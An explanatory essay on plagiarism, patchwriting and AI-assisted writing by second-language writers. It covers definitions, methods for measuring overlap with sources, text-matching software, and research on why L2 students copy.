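# Plagiarism, authorship and AI-generated text in second-language writing

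## What plagiarism, patchwriting and AI-assisted writing are

A second-language (L2) writer writes in a language learned after their first (L1). Most of the research concerns people who write in English: international students at British, American or Australian universities, students elsewhere whose university teaches in English, and scholars who publish in English because their field's journals do. Teachers and misconduct panels have long accused these writers of plagiarism, roughly the unacknowledged use of other people's words or ideas, more often than they accuse others. Özgür Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, reports that international students are reported two to three times as often as domestic students, although their rates of actual misconduct are similar. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, these writers have also had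 software that produces fluent English on request.

University students writing in a second language have to read sources, report them accurately and credit them, all while using their own words. This can be harder for them than for fluent writers, who have several ways to rephrase a sentence, because they may know only the source's way of putting the point well. *Writing in the AI era*, an essay on teaching L2 writing, describes the double burden of learning a discipline's conventions while managing unfamiliar vocabulary and rhetoric and, for some students, an unfamiliar script. Çelik treats passing a language test at admission as a baseline from which learning continues.

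### Plagiarism and the dispute over intention

Diane Pecorari, in *Plagiarism and English for academic purposes*, finds three widely accepted criteria in short definitions of plagiarism: the material came from someone else, the writer reused it, and the reuse was inappropriate. The Open University in Britain, for example, defines plagiarism as using "someone else's words, ideas or work" without acknowledgement.

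The word "inappropriate" matters here because some copying is fine. Davis and Morley (2019), in *How much can you Copy?*, asked 45 academics at two UK universities whether a novice could reuse each of 32 stock phrases. For some phrases, such as "the findings of this study", 95% approved, and one of those phrases was eleven words long. Eight of the academics said in interviews that a phrase was safe to take if it was not a unique construction, expressed no opinion and contained no words specific to the topic. Approval fell as phrases got longer, but there is no agreed number of words at which copying becomes plagiarism.

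Academics disagree about a fourth criterion, intention. Some hold that plagiarism is a kind of cheating and so requires an intent to deceive. Others judge the text alone, and the University of Sydney tells its students that accidental copying counts too. The University of Oxford's *Plagiarism* page for students does not mention intent in its definition, but only "intentional or reckless plagiarism" is a disciplinary offence there.

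Pecorari coined the term *textual plagiarism* for any unacknowledged reuse of a source's words or ideas, whether or not the writer meant to deceive, and *prototypical plagiarism* for the kind that is meant to deceive. The broader term is useful because a teacher usually has only the text to go on, and an honest mistake can look exactly like deliberate deception.

Much of the textual plagiarism that concerns language teachers is *patchwriting*. Rebecca Moore Howard, who introduced the term, defined it in 1993 as copying from a source and then deleting some words, altering the grammar or "plugging in one-for-one synonym-substitutes" (quoted in Davis and Morley). Here is an invented sentence by a fictional author, Lind, followed by three ways a student might use it.

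| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Lind's sentence | Farmers who lost a harvest to flooding were far less likely to borrow again, even when lenders cut the interest rate. |
| Copied | Farmers who lost a harvest to flooding were far less likely to borrow again, even when lenders cut the interest rate. |
| Patchwritten | Farmers who had lost a crop to floods were much less likely to take loans again, even when banks lowered the interest rate. |
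| Paraphrased | After a flood has ruined a crop, Lind found, cheaper credit is not enough to restore farmers' willingness to borrow. |

The copied version would be acceptable with quotation marks and Lind's name. The patchwritten version follows Lind's sentence clause by clause, so adding "according to Lind" would credit the finding but still present the sentence as the student's own. To write the paraphrase, the student had to work out what the finding meant and write a new sentence from that understanding. The paraphrase still needs Lind's name because the finding is Lind's.

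Scholars disagree about what to call the patchwritten version. Howard rejects the label of plagiarism and treats patchwriting as a stage in learning to write. Pecorari classifies it as textual plagiarism, but not the prototypical kind. Brian Martin's *Automated plagiarism* (2026) calls much the same act "paraphrasing plagiarism" when a student changes words to hide the source. They all read the sentence the same way but disagree about the writer, and finding out why a particular writer patchwrites takes separate inquiry.

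### What a language model does, and where its words come from

A language model is a program fitted to a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could follow the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the calculation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write essays this way. They also correct, reword and translate text, and *AI-assisted text* means text produced or changed in any of these ways. The training texts shape the numbers inside the model, but the model does not retrieve them as it writes. It works from an identifiable document only if somebody connects it to a search engine or pastes a document into the request.

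A generated sentence therefore tends to have many small influences and no source in the ordinary sense. Finding out which training texts most influenced an output is still an open problem, according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026). The strict test would be to remove a text from the training data, train the model again and see what changes, but doing this for every text would take too much computation for a large model. The researchers instead estimated influence in two small models they had trained themselves, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. They found that influence on style was typically spread over many passages. A student has no practical way to trace a chatbot's paragraph back to the texts that influenced it.

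Language models sometimes copy existing text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando et al., 2024) tested chatbots on ordinary writing tasks and found that 7% to 15% of their output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so many of these strings were stock phrases, and only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters. However, the median overlap for human writers was zero, and the models' explanatory prose, which is closer to what students write, overlapped at least three times as much as their fiction.

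Long copies are rarer. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models. When the prompts were made of ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. These models lacked the further training that chatbots receive, but tests of recent chatbots suggest the same. *StoryScope* (2026) flagged 0.70% of 50,672 comparisons between an AI story and its human counterpart as possible memorization. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), OpenAI models as recent as GPT-6-sol wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones and did not reproduce the originals.

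Text written by a language model can contain other people's ideas without crediting them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work behind 50 research documents that a language model had written. The experts judged that 24% of them either paraphrased an existing method step for step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the original researchers confirmed the matches. None of the documents credited the originals. So although it is fair to assume that a model's wording has no source to cite, it is unsafe to assume the same about its ideas. An L2 writer runs little risk of taking somebody's work when asking for better grammar, but a real risk when asking for a research proposal.

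### Whether using it is plagiarism

A student who has ChatGPT write an essay and submits it without saying so has reused material without acknowledging it. It is less clear that the material came from *someone else*.

Under several standard definitions, presenting AI-generated text as one's own is not plagiarism, because the text is not another person's work. *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), published by ALLEA, the federation of European academies, defines plagiarism as using "other people's work or ideas" without proper credit. It lists hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication as a separate unacceptable practice. The US Office of Research Integrity's definition also refers to another person, as an opinion article in eCampus News (2026) points out. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports that some philosophers regard AI outputs as "authorless works",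 which would mean there is nobody to credit.

Oxford dealt with the difficulty by changing its definition. In 2020 the definition referred to "someone else's work or ideas", according to a copy on a teaching website, compisle's *Plagiarism*. The current version refers to "another source" instead and explicitly includes AI-generated material used without prior authorisation. The university's Bodleian Libraries confirm that Oxford made the change to cover AI. A second University of Oxford page, also titled *Plagiarism*, still refers to "other people's work or ideas" and then adds AI material to the list, which is consistent only if a language model counts as a person.

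Martin sees no need for such repairs and holds that submitting AI text without acknowledgement is plagiarism. Martin compares it to using the work of speechwriters and ghostwriters, who agree to go uncredited and are paid for it. Plagiarism does not require a victim who objects, since a student who buys an essay is not excused because the essay mill pays its staff. But unlike a model, a speechwriter is a person. Martin argues that the model plagiarises from the people whose writing is in its training data, so the student "plagiarises from a plagiariser". *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses the same phrase as Martin's title for misattribution built into how models generate text, whatever the user intends.

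This is a serious charge when it concerns ideas with a traceable origin, like those that Gupta and Pruthi's experts identified. If it also covered ordinary sentences, it would apply to every competent writer of academic English, because they all picked up phrases from texts they could not now list. L2 writers learn such phrases deliberately, on their teachers' advice. Martin allows for some of this by exempting spelling and grammar checks, since relying on a human copyeditor for those has never counted as plagiarism.

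The other approach is to call the misconduct something other than plagiarism. According to a piece in eCampus News, a student who uses AI where the rules forbid it has cheated, and one who submits a machine's reasoning as proof of competence has misrepresented what they learned. *ENAI Recommendations on the ethical use of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Foltynek, Bjelobaba and colleagues, 2023), written for the European Network for Academic Integrity, proposes the term "unauthorised content generation" for academic work produced with "unapproved or undeclared human or technological assistance". The term covers both bought and AI-generated essays.

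In *Forget Plagiarism*, Savulescu and Schuklenk argue that journals should abandon the concept of plagiarism. Their main reason is that anyone can now use a machine to reword stolen text until no one can prove the theft. That is a reason to lose hope of enforcing the rules, but the text is still stolen. They are more persuasive about credit, which they would base on the work's originality, its usefulness and the person's contribution.

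"False claim of authorship" seems the better description of what the student with the ChatGPT essay did, because it fits whether or not another person wrote the words. It also lets investigators focus on what the student did and claimed to have done, which they can establish, whereas a search for the source of AI text will usually find nothing. Local rules still apply, though. Oxford defines the same act as plagiarism, so a student there cannot use the philosophers' doubts as a defence.

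### The same correction in three settings

Suppose an L2 writer pastes a paragraph into Claude and asks it to correct the English. Claude corrects the articles and prepositions and smooths a few clumsy sentences, but keeps the same claims in the same order.

In a language class, that correction does for students what they came to learn to do themselves. Pecorari (2023) observes in *Generative AI* that in most subjects an essay is a way to show knowledge, but in L2 writing students are meant to learn how to produce the text itself. Çelik adds that English is part of what the teacher grades there, so a student who leaves the language to a machine can lose both the practice and the marks.

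In a degree subject such as economics, examiners mostly assess the subject, but clear expression usually earns some marks too, though how many is often vague. *ChatGPT, Plagiarism, and Multilingual Students' Learning to Write* (Du and Tate, 2024) points out that multilingual students are learning the subject and the language together. Universities set different limits on AI use. Oxford would require prior authorisation for AI language correction in any assessed work, and its science division, MPLS, treats substantive AI writing in a thesis, such as a literature review, as plagiarism. A common compromise lets students use AI for brainstorming but not for generating text. Çelik objects that this rule suits people who never struggled to produce the language, and that L2 writers cannot separate language from content so neatly.

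People read research journals for the findings, and nobody grades the authors on their English. Martin notes that using a model to improve expression seems more acceptable in research than using one to write the paper, especially for authors working in a second language. Even specialists in detecting plagiarism use models this way. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026), a report on a competition for plagiarism-detection software, states that the organisers used Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT for language editing and help with code, and that they take responsibility for the result.

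*Assistance* is help that leaves the work being judged to the writer, while *substitution* does that work for them. The same correction from Claude is substitution in a graded grammar exercise and assistance in a journal article.

Du and Tate come close to judging authorship by what the software does when they contrast a tool that rewrites a student's text with one that points out problems and gives examples. In their view, a student who gets only pointers still makes the choices and remains the author. That is sensible advice for a writing class, but in a journal it would rule out a thorough language edit, which few editors object to. *Writing in the AI era* similarly contrasts a dictionary, which supports a writer's choices, with a model, which supplies finished text that the writer can adopt almost unchanged. The same essay warns that arguing over assistance and replacement can reduce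 a question about teaching to one about obeying rules, when it matters more whether the writer can answer for the claims in the text. The distinction remains hard to apply in a degree course, because it depends on how much of the mark is for English, which students often do not know.

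## Comparing a text with its sources

A teacher who suspects a student of patchwriting can compare the student's paragraph with the source. Researchers do the same with many texts, and they need a numerical measure to compare writers. Pecorari observes that they have not agreed on one. Some report the share of a text's words that came from its sources, others report the length of the copied strings, and one team that used software to search for plagiarism did not say how much matching text counted as plagiarism. There is also no accepted benchmark for how unusual a phrase must be before its presence in both texts counts as evidence of copying.

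### Counting the shared words

Many later studies use a method that Keck (2006) introduced in *The Use of Paraphrase in Summary Writing*. In each paraphrase, the researcher marks the *unique links*, which are exact words or phrases that can be traced to only one part of the source. A single word counts only if it carries some content, so "to" alone does not. Words that recur elsewhere in the source are *general links*. These are mostly the topic and its technical terms, which are hard to avoid, so they do not count as copying. The researcher then divides the number of words in unique links by the number of words in the paraphrase, leaving out any reporting phrase such as "Lind's survey found that".

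The result places the paraphrase in one of four types. *Paraphrased Texts in the Literature Review Section of Undergraduate Theses* (Asmanda and Al Hafizh, 2021) defines a Near Copy as 50% or more, a Minimal Revision as 20% to 49%, a Moderate Revision as 1% to 19%, and a Substantial Revision as having no unique links. *Exploring Paraphrase Performances and Strategies of Graduate Student Writing* (Çeşme, 2022) uses the same range for Minimal Revision and describes the borrowings in Moderate Revisions as mostly single words or two-word phrases.

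The source is again Lind's invented sentence: "Farmers who lost a harvest to flooding were far less likely to borrow again, even when lenders cut the interest rate." Suppose the rest of Lind's article repeatedly mentions farmers and flooding, so those two words are general links. Each paraphrase below is 20 words long, with its unique links in bold.

| Paraphrase | Linked words | Type |
|---|---|---|
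| Farmers whose crops flooding destroyed **were far less likely to borrow again**, regardless of whether **lenders cut the interest rate**. | 12 (60%) | Near Copy |
| After flooding destroyed their crops, farmers became **less likely to** seek another loan, and lowering **the interest rate** changed little. | 6 (30%) | Minimal Revision |
| Cheaper credit did little to restore demand for loans among farmers once flooding had ruined what they had been growing. | 0 (0%) | Substantial Revision |

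A Moderate Revision of this length would have one to three linked words. According to Asmanda and Al Hafizh, Keck considers Near Copies unacceptable, Minimal Revisions doubtful and the other two types acceptable.

Leaving the reporting phrase out of the word count can change a paraphrase's category. A 20-word paraphrase with 11 linked words is a Near Copy at 55%, but if the four words "Lind's survey found that" were also counted, the share would fall to 46% and the paraphrase would become a Minimal Revision.

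The types are also less exact than they look. The earlier patchwritten version of Lind's sentence reads, "Farmers who had lost a crop to floods were much less likely to take loans again, even when banks lowered the interest rate." Of its 23 words, 11 (48%) are in copied strings such as "less likely to" and "again, even when", which makes it a Minimal Revision. A coder who also counts "farmers who" as copied gets 57%, which makes it a Near Copy.

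A bigger weakness is that the count ignores sentence structure. A student who kept Lind's clauses in order and replaced every content word with a synonym would be patchwriting in Howard's sense, but could still score a Substantial Revision. Çeşme asked 12 doctoral students at a Turkish university to paraphrase a page of English, and 10 of them followed the original's order exactly. Only 11 of the group's 117 sentences were Near Copies.

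### Whether L2 writers copy more

Keck applied the method to summaries by 79 L1 and 74 L2 students at a US university. Both groups wrote about five paraphrases per summary, but the L2 writers produced significantly more Near Copies (17% against 5%). The L1 writers produced more Moderate and Substantial Revisions.

Keck (2014) returned to this comparison in *Copying, Paraphrasing, and Academic Writing Development* and found that a small number of students who copied extensively could account for the L2 group's higher rate. An average can hide this. If three students in a class of 20 hand in summaries made up entirely of Near Copies and the other 17 write none, the class average is 15%, although no student's own rate is close to that. Keck also found that L1 and L2 writers chose many of the same passages to use, and that novices in both groups relied on the source more than experienced writers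 did. A student's first language is therefore a poor reason to expect copying or to watch that student more closely.

The students were also summarizing a text that the researcher had supplied. A student who knows that the reader has the source has less reason to reword it or name its author than a student writing an essay from a dozen articles.

Later studies using Keck's types have had very different results. Asmanda and Al Hafizh classified 49 paraphrases from 11 undergraduate theses at an Indonesian university, and 27 (55%) were Near Copies. In Çeşme's study of Turkish students, the figure was 9%. These students were more advanced, but they also knew that paraphrasing was the task and had two weeks to do a single page. The scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the difference was due to skill and how much to the conditions of the task.

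L1 students patchwrite too. The best-known evidence comes from the Citation Project, a series of American studies in which Howard took part. Its researchers coded 174 papers by first-year students at 16 US institutions, from community colleges to Ivy League universities. Patchwriting was the most common form of plagiarism they found, and students tended to cite only the first few pages of a source. Pecorari notes that most of the project's writers were believed to have English as their first language. This is too vague to give a rate for L1 writers or to show that they patchwrite as often as L2 writers, but it does show that patchwriting is common among new students and that writing in a second language does not explain it.

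### What text-matching software counts

In Keck's studies the researcher already knew the source, but a teacher marking an essay often does not. Text-matching software helps to find it. Programs such as Turnitin break a document into short strings of words, search for them in an index of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, and highlight any matches. The similarity score is the percentage of the document that is highlighted. It depends on the settings, since a teacher can exclude quotations and the bibliography and set a minimum length for matches.

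A score of 10% on a 2,000-word essay means 200 matching words. These could be one copied passage or 25 eight-word stock phrases of the kind that the academics in Davis and Morley's study were happy for students to reuse.

*Gauging the effectiveness of anti-plagiarism software* begins with a case from Hong Kong. In 2010 a teacher ran a student's essay through Turnitin and found that 38% of it matched several websites. The institute expelled the student for repeated plagiarism, with this report as the decisive evidence. Another student in the course scored even higher but had done nothing wrong. The assignment was to analyse a text, and the student had pasted several paragraphs of that text into the essay.

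The teacher then went through the matches in essays by two classes of 22 graduate students, nearly all of them L1 speakers of Chinese, with the software set to ignore matches shorter than six words. One class had never heard of Turnitin. On average 12.1% of their text matched something, and the teacher sorted the matches by hand:

| What the matching text was | Average share of the essay |
|---|---|
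| Copying that the teacher judged deliberate | 4.8% |
| Copying with a citation but without proper quotation | 3.6% |
| Coincidental matches and near copies | 3.9% |

The teacher judged only about two-fifths of the matching text to be deceptive, and acknowledges that inferring intention from the text alone is not proof. The software was still useful because it exposed a serious case of copying that the teacher had missed when grading. Turnitin warned in its manual that the percentages are not an assessment of whether a student has plagiarised.

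The second class saw a demonstration of Turnitin and could check drafts before submitting them. Their average score was 4.1%, and hardly any of the matching text looked deliberately copied. The teacher saw this as evidence of deterrence, which is plausible, although the students were not randomly assigned to the classes. The teacher also noted that students with access to the reports could adjust their wording until the matches disappeared.

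The software also misses a lot of plagiarism. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltynek et al., 2020) reports a trial of 15 web-based systems by researchers from seven countries, using documents in eight languages. Some systems found part of the plagiarised material, but none reliably found all of it, and they sometimes flagged text that was not plagiarised. Copying can escape detection if it is reworded. In *A Grammatical Analysis of Undergraduate Paraphrasing Strategies*, Keck (2010) examined summaries by 124 L1 and 103 L2 students and found that most of their paraphrases contained no copied string of five words or more. A program that looks for exact matches of at least six words would highlight nothing in those paraphrases.

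A high similarity score is a reason to read the highlighted passages in the report, but a low score does not rule out plagiarism.

### When software does the rewording

Students could automate rewording before ChatGPT. *Digital Plagiarism in Second Language Writing* (Vasilopoulos, 2019) lists online paraphrasing software and translation tools among the technologies that made plagiarism easier. *Paraphrase or plagiarism?* (Roe, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) notes that students used automated paraphrasing tools before generative AI because paraphrasing is so difficult. L2 students could also run an article in Chinese, for example, through a translator and get English sentences that matched nothing in the index.

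Simpler paraphrasing tools replaced words one at a time. A tool that did not recognise "interest rate" as a unit might turn it into "curiosity proportion", and such an odd phrase could lead a teacher to question where the text came from. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence in idiomatic English with a new structure, so this clue is usually missing.

Suppose a student pastes Lind's sentence into Claude, asks for a paraphrase and gets the third version in the table above. It has no unique links, so it counts as a Substantial Revision under Keck's method. The student has reworded nothing and may not have understood Lind's sentence. Another student could have written the same 20 words after an hour with the article and a dictionary, and the score would be the same.

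Keck's calculation still measures how far the wording has moved from the source. When rewording nearly always took effort from the writer, teachers and researchers could fairly take low overlap as evidence of that effort. Low overlap is no longer fair evidence unless somebody watched the writing happen. For the same reason, a study of essays written at home can no longer treat a rise in Substantial Revisions as a sign that students are learning to paraphrase.

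High overlap has kept more of its value as evidence. A Near Copy still shows that the wording came from the source, whether a person or a model copied it. It may even count slightly in the student's favour, since someone determined to hide the copying could have had a model reword the passage in seconds.

This makes an overlap threshold unfair in a new way, because it catches L2 writers who patchwrite by hand but not those who leave the whole job to a machine. Roe and colleagues studied international students on a preparatory English course in Singapore and found that they mostly reworded sentence by sentence, using mechanical methods. A threshold is most likely to catch these students, who could easily avoid it by using a paraphrasing tool.

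Finding out who reworded a source requires evidence from outside the finished text. Vasilopoulos asked L2 students to record their screens while they worked on a research paper and interviewed them at several stages. The recordings showed the students moving between sources, dictionaries and drafts, which comparing the final paper with its sources could not have revealed. But some students did not hand over complete recordings, even though they had agreed to take part in the research.

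### What a comparison can still find

Comparing a text with its sources is still worthwhile if the reader looks at more than wording. If the student leaves out Lind's name, even the third paraphrase uses Lind's work without acknowledgment, and anyone with the article open can see that. Finding the right article is harder, because matching software will not help and the reader has to know the field, like the experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study who traced AI-written research proposals to earlier papers.

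The references need a separate check. One student in the Hong Kong study copied a sentence from a journal article, including its two citations, and changed only one word. The cited works existed, but the student had presented another author's reading as their own. Comparing the sentence with the article revealed this at once.

A student may also cite a work that does not exist. A language model without web search may attach a plausible title to the name of a real researcher. Searching for the title, author and journal together usually shows whether the work exists. If it does, the next step is to check whether it supports the claim, since a real article may still be irrelevant. A reference that nobody can find is good evidence that the student did not read the work, but weaker evidence of AI use, since students also copy faulty references from other people's bibliographies.

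A paraphrase can also get the source wrong. Çeşme had to add a fifth type, *Deviated Meaning*, to Keck's four to classify 12 of the 117 sentences. These 12 sentences contained 16 unique links in total, compared with 48 in the 11 Near Copies, so many of them would have passed as acceptable paraphrases if judged only by overlap. The writers were doctoral students in English language teaching, so the problem is not limited to beginners. The Citation Project and Pecorari's 2003 study of L2 postgraduates also found distorted sources, which Pecorari takes as a sign that the writers' academic reading and writing skills were still developing.

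A model can make the same kind of mistake in better English. "Flooding left farmers unable to afford credit" reads well and shares no unique links with Lind's sentence, but it misstates Lind's finding that farmers avoided loans even when the loans became cheaper. Whether the student or the software introduced the error, a teacher can ask the student to explain it while they look at Lind's article together.

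## Finding out why a second-language writer copied

Comparing a student's text with its source shows how the student used the source's words, but seldom why. In *Research student and supervisor evaluation of intertextuality practices*, Crocker and Shaw (2002) give three reasons why learners break the rules on using sources: criminal intent, ignorance, or too limited a command of the language to do anything else. Other researchers point to the writer's culture, or see copying as a normal stage in learning to write. Teachers need to know the reason because a penalty will not teach an honest student to paraphrase, and a lesson on citation will not help a student who knew the rule and broke it deliberately.

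### Deceit, and a study of 17 postgraduates

Universities often treat plagiarism as a matter of honesty. Walden (2009), in a review of Pecorari's book *Academic Writing and Plagiarism*, observes that university policies use terms like charges and penalties, and that academics talk about theft. Park (2003) surveyed the literature for British universities and described plagiarism as a growing problem. Pecorari doubts that it is growing, because few studies have measured the change and those few offer no strong evidence of a dramatic rise. Even proof that copying had increased would not show how many of the writers meant to deceive anyone.

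Pecorari's *Good and original* (2003) examined that question through the work of 17 postgraduates writing in a second language at British universities. In another review of the book, Bain Butler (2011) reports that nine were master's students, who supplied early drafts, and eight had written doctoral theses, which Pecorari read in the final versions held by university libraries. Bain Butler adds that their subjects ranged from engineering to the humanities.

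Pecorari compared the students' texts with their sources by hand, checking whether the students credited ideas to the right source, marked borrowed wording as borrowed, and reported the content accurately. Three measures described how heavily a text depended on its sources: the share of its words that came from them, the share copied without any sign of quotation, and the length of the copied strings. If 60 words of a 100-word passage came from a source and 20 of those were in quotation marks, the first measure would be 60% and the second 40%. Pecorari then interviewed some of the students and their supervisors.

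Textual plagiarism was common, although its extent varied greatly among the students. The supervisors of the nine master's students had not noticed it. Pecorari concluded that the writers "had not learned, and were unlikely to learn" that their use of sources could get them into trouble. According to the summary of *Original Reproductions* (2005), the thesis behind the study, the interviews and texts together "strongly suggest absence of intention to plagiarize".

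A further analysis in 2006 helps to explain how somebody could reach the end of a doctorate without learning this. The students came close to the visible norms of their discipline, such as a preference for citing research articles over books, but strayed further from the norms that readers cannot see. A published article does not show whether an unquoted sentence came from another source, so a student cannot learn the convention for reusing wording by reading articles.

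This is a good explanation, but the same pattern would fit a careful cheat, who would also follow the visible rules and break the hidden ones. Students asked about their copying also have a reason to plead ignorance, and Pecorari concedes that it is very difficult to tell a genuine mistake from a pretended one. The study is strong evidence that extensive copying does not prove deceit, but with 17 writers, only some of whom gave interviews, it cannot show how often L2 students cheat. Lankamp (2008), in *Plagiarism by Non-Native Speaker Student Writers*, examined eight more graduate students and also attributed their copying to ignorance of the rules, trouble with writing, or both.

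A student's claim not to have known the rules is more believable when teachers disagree about them too. In *University teachers discussing plagiarism*, Pecorari and Shaw (2010) showed eight teachers at Swedish universities five extracts from two British master's theses in biology, with the words that also appeared in the source marked in red. The teachers agreed about only one extract, which was 311 words long and had all but 28 words in common with its source. All eight found it unacceptable, but only three called it plagiarism, and one of the three soon had second thoughts. One of the teachers in Crocker and Shaw's interviews had been willing to accept "the odd half-page here or there", which is about the length of that extract.

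Confusion about the rules is not limited to L2 writers either. *Accidental Plagiarism in Higher Education, Part II* cites earlier research in which only about half of 423 psychology students correctly answered four questions on recognising plagiarism. Only a minority could rephrase a passage without plagiarising it.

### Culture, and the charge of stereotyping

The cultural explanation holds that an act can be plagiarism in one culture and acceptable in another. In one version, students from certain countries, usually those with a Confucian heritage, have learned by memorising and repeating, and nobody has asked them for originality. In another, students have learned to respect their teachers so greatly that they assume a teacher has read everything and will recognise a borrowed passage, which makes quotation marks unnecessary and perhaps even insulting.

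Research on plagiarism in L2 writing goes back to the mid-1980s, as Pecorari and Petrić (2014) note in *Plagiarism in second-language writing*. In one of the first articles, Matalene (1985) wrote about China as an American writing teacher. Deckert reported on students in Hong Kong in 1993, and Pennycook replied the following year. Scollon (1995) and Pennycook (1996) then questioned the rule against plagiarism as well as the students, arguing that ideas about who owns words are products of a culture.

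Ideas about owning words may well have a local history, but it does not follow that a particular student from Shanghai copied a paragraph because of a Chinese upbringing. The claim about upbringing is about what people do, and researchers can test it.

Pecorari describes one of the few direct tests, which Wheeler carried out in Japan in 2009. Wheeler gave students a text that a fellow student had supposedly written, and they rated it well. They lowered their ratings after seeing the published article that the text was heavily copied from. They preferred a second text, which used the same article but changed more of the wording. Between the two ratings of the first text, the only change was that the students had learned about the copying, so that must have been what they disliked. Wheeler concluded that Japanese students plagiarise because they do not understand what plagiarism involves, not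 because their culture approves of it.

Disapproving of someone else's copying is easier than avoiding it in one's own essay, so this result fits the explanation that the students copied because they lacked the skill to avoid it. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that they saw nothing wrong with copying.

Bikowski and Gui (2018) found a difference that looks more cultural when they showed Chinese students videos of a writer working from sources. Students studying in the United States were more likely to describe what they saw with Chinese words for plagiarism or other negative terms, while those in China more often chose neutral words. The researchers took this as a sign that American education had changed the students' understanding. If so, teaching can change it, though students who go abroad may already differ from those who stay.

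Roe and colleagues also review research that counts against the cultural explanation. One study found no difference between Australian and Asian students in how they understood plagiarism or how serious they thought it was. Another found that individualists plagiarised more than collectivists, whatever their background. Li and Flowerdew went through Chinese material from the 1950s and 1960s and found that plagiarism was not traditionally acceptable in China.

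Critics also object that the explanation stereotypes people. In the title of a 2006 article on overseas students and plagiarism, Phan Le Ha asked "stereotypes again?", and Gu and Brooks warned that focusing on culture can make teachers dismissive of how Chinese students learn. The stereotype can do harm even when a teacher means it kindly, because a teacher who expects Chinese students to copy will check their essays more closely and find more copying.

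Asking about a student's earlier schooling is more useful than asking about their nationality. EduTechWiki, a wiki on educational technology, summarises a 2005 study by Handa and Power, who found that undergraduate classes in India neither expected nor taught referencing. A student from such a class may be new to citation because no one has taught it to them. The teacher can find this out by asking what the student has written before.

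### Copying as a stage of learning

Before Howard named patchwriting, Hull and Rose (1989) described a nursing student who relied on her sources' language and changed some of the wording to make it hers. They wanted her teachers to stop worrying about error for a while and encourage her to imitate. Howard built on this in 1995, arguing that patchwriting helps newcomers enter an academic community and that punishing it obstructs their learning.

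An article in Science Editor quotes a writer named Chou, who learned English academic conventions by imitating good models. She says this taught her to use transition words, condense sentences and make paragraphs coherent. According to the article, patchwriting has some merit in a draft but none in a finished manuscript.

If patchwriting is a stage, it should be common among beginners in any language and become rarer with experience. The evidence mostly supports this. According to Gardiner, the Citation Project found patchwriting at least once in half of its first-year papers. Keck's comparison of L1 and L2 writers also suggested that experience matters. Gilmore and colleagues (2010) found less plagiarism among postgraduates who had studied longer and who cited more primary research.

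Those studies compare different people, but a researcher has to follow the same writers over time to see them learn. Mary Davis (2013) followed three L2 students at a British university for two years, through a preparatory course and a master's degree. Petrić and Harwood's *Tracing Changes in the Citing Practices of a Master's Student* reports that all three made progress but only one became competent. Davis looked at four excerpts of 50 to 100 words from each student. That is at most 400 words per student over two years, so one unusually good or bad excerpt could change how much progress a student seems to have made.

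Petrić and Harwood followed one student, whom they call Janet, for a year at a British university. She came from East Asia and had done little writing from sources in any language. The first draft of her first essay had 11 citations to four sources, and nearly two-thirds of them included a direct quotation. In her dissertation's literature review, which had 82 citations to 24 sources, fewer than a fifth included a quotation. It took a preparatory course, eleven more essays and the dissertation for Janet to move from inserting other people's sentences to writing about their work.

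Teaching can speed this up, but the improvement may be uneven. Wette (2010) gave 78 undergraduates in New Zealand eight hours of instruction on using sources. Afterwards, the students did much less unacknowledged copying, but new problems appeared, including inaccurate paraphrases. An instructor who checked only for copying would have missed these problems.

A case from Leki's research shows why a teacher should not try to sort students permanently into cheats and learners. Ian, an L2 undergraduate, was at first cynical about writing from sources and broke the rules when it suited him, which fitted the first explanation. A few years later he had become interested in his subject and cited properly, which seemed to support the third.

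None of this proves that patchwriting causes the improvement, because Janet and Davis's students were also reading, attending classes and getting feedback. Pecorari points out that, more than 30 years after Hull and Rose, researchers had not explored the benefits of encouraging students to imitate, and proposes following writers for a year while they imitate. "Stage" may also be too hopeful a word, since it suggests that every writer moves past patchwriting.

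### Tasks beyond the writer's English

A student can know the rule, intend to follow it and still be unable to. The subtitle of Currie's *Staying Out of Trouble* (1998) connects apparent plagiarism with "academic survival". Abasi and Akbari's *Are We Encouraging Patchwriting?* (2008) turned attention to the courses. When a course sets more reading than L2 students can manage, in texts too complicated for them, patchwriting is more feasible than rewording everything. Indonesian researchers cited in Alhodithi's *Saudi University EFL Students' Understanding of Plagiarism* (2026) named similar triggers: difficult texts, lack of time and too little instruction.

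A second-language writer may copy because they have difficulty with reading or with writing. To find out which, Pecorari suggests pointing to a copied passage and asking the student why they used those words. A student who was unsure what the source meant may have kept its wording to avoid distorting it. Another may have understood the source but doubted they could word it as well. The first student needs help with reading, and more practice in rewording sentences will do little for them.

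Reading problems are easy to miss because the copied sentence is correct. Howard, Serviss and Rodrigue studied 18 student research papers in *Writing from Sources, Writing from Sentences* (2010) and found that none summarised a source. The students paraphrased, copied or patchwrote individual sentences, which made the researchers wonder how well the students had understood the sources as a whole.

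Fear of being accused of plagiarism can make a student's rewording worse. Roe and colleagues followed Pecorari's suggestion and asked students in Singapore about particular passages. They think the students may have reworded mechanically partly to avoid such accusations, and they trace the rest to earlier teaching. A student who worries mainly about matching the source will change as many words as possible, including technical terms that should stay.

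Flowerdew and Li (2007) studied Chinese science postgraduates who were writing articles for publication and who copied on purpose, seeing it as a way to improve their English. Some kept lists of useful expressions, such as "Here we report", which most academics would let anybody use. Others kept published articles to hand while writing and copied long, specific strings of words from them into their own articles.

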